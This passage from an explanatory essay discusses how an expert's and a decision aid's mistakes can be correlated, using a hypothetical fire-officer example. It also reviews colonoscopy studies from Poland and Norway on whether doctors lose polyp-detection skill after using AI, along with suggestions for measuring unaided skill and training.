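If the aid's mistakes are independent of the officer's, the officer can be much more confident when the aid agrees. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the aid misses more than half of the officer's mistakes, and if it is 1, the aid adds nothing.

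An aid that uses the same cues as the officer in the same way will share many of the officer's mistakes, but their mistakes can be correlated even if they reason quite differently. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 fires are of an unfamiliar kind, such as fires in houses with a new type of floor. The officer and the aid are each wrong at 55% of these fires and 5% of the others, and within each group their mistakes are independent. Each is still wrong at 10% of fires overall, but the correlation is now 0.25. About 300 of the 325 fires where both are wrong are unfamiliar. When the officer and the aid agree at an unfamiliar fire, they are wrong 60% of the time.

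An aid that learned from the same fires as the officer can therefore share the officer's blind spots, even if it uses a different algorithm. Giving the aid different information is more useful than changing its algorithm. An aid that reasons exactly as the officer does, but can also look up how the floor was built, might catch a mistake that a more sophisticated program trained on past fires would miss.

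Showing the advice early can also lead people to make the same mistakes as the aid, when their mistakes would otherwise be independent. In the Ohio State study, the nurses and the program had different weaknesses when they worked separately, but nurses who saw a misleading prediction tended to make the program's mistake. The first row of the table applies only if the officer reaches a view before seeing the aid's recommendation.

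### Finding polyps without the program

Experts can catch an aid's mistakes only while they have the skill to do so. A nurse who reads the aid's prediction before looking at the patient doesn't make an independent guess, so she can't learn from a wrong one. Over the years, an aid could remove much of the practice and feedback that intuition depends on.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the video while the doctor works. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of patients when they used such a program and in 36.7% when they did not.

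Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the program's introduction with 648 that doctors performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

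If that drop and the eight-point benefit from the trials both held in one clinic, the clinic would have to use the program in at least 43% of its colonoscopies for the benefit to offset the drop. The drop would also cast doubt on the benefit, because doctors in some trials may already have become used to the program and done worse than usual without it, making the program look better than it is. Zhou points out that nobody can tell whether this happened without checking how each trial chose its doctors.

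But the Polish study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The patients differed before and after, and although the researchers adjusted for several differences, others may remain. They didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the program arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and slightly more cancers (eight instead of six).

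Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, so the doctors may instead have changed their habits. Zhou mentions an experiment with colonoscopy videos in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the program was on. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less thoroughly when the program is off. This habit would be just as bad for the patient as a loss of skill, but probably easier to reverse.

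### A later trial in Norway

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI program, then with one, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

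| | Before | With the program | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the program, and the researchers had expected them to keep this improvement. After allowing for differences between doctors, the researchers found that none of it remained. The 36.3% is misleadingly high because the doctors who found the most polyps did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase, while three others did only 14, 17 and 25.

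The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors. Its confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used the program, and it left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which these programs help a great deal in finding and for which a less careful search might do the most harm. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the program completely, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Switching may make it harder to get back into the habit of searching. Sánchez's review, published four months after the Norwegian trial, cites only the Polish study on loss of skill, so fear of such a loss may spread faster than the evidence justifies.

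### Keeping and building skill

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that losing some skill is acceptable if a tool reliably takes over the task and doctors put the effort into something else, such as examining parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They consider the loss unsafe when nobody can cope with the tool failing. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

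Measuring unaided skill separately is the more urgent of the two recommendations. A hospital that measures results only while the aid is running will not notice a loss of skill until the aid fails. Colonoscopy clinics can measure unaided skill fairly quickly because each doctor examines hundreds of patients. A fire commander may face only a few dangerous fires a year, so a fire service would have to use simulations. Commanders also have less practice to spare. If an aid takes over the routine decisions, the commander gets fewer chances to learn what a normal fire looks like, which they need to know to notice an abnormal one.

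AI could also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had trained with a detection program to doctors who had trained conventionally, and report that the first group later did better colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so the difference may have come from the individuals rather than their training. The Norwegian doctors used a program that marked each polyp as it appeared, which gives a learner little reason to search. A training program could instead have learners mark a recording first and then show them what they missed, much as ShadowBox trainees rank the options before they see the experts' ranking.

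The difficult cases from a joint test would make good material for this. A fire service could stop a recording shortly before its program gave wrong advice, ask officers what they expected to happen next, and only then show them the advice and the outcome. The officers would practise their own judgement and learn where the program fails. Using recordings also avoids the main objection to practising on real patients with the AI off, which is that a patient may go without a useful program.
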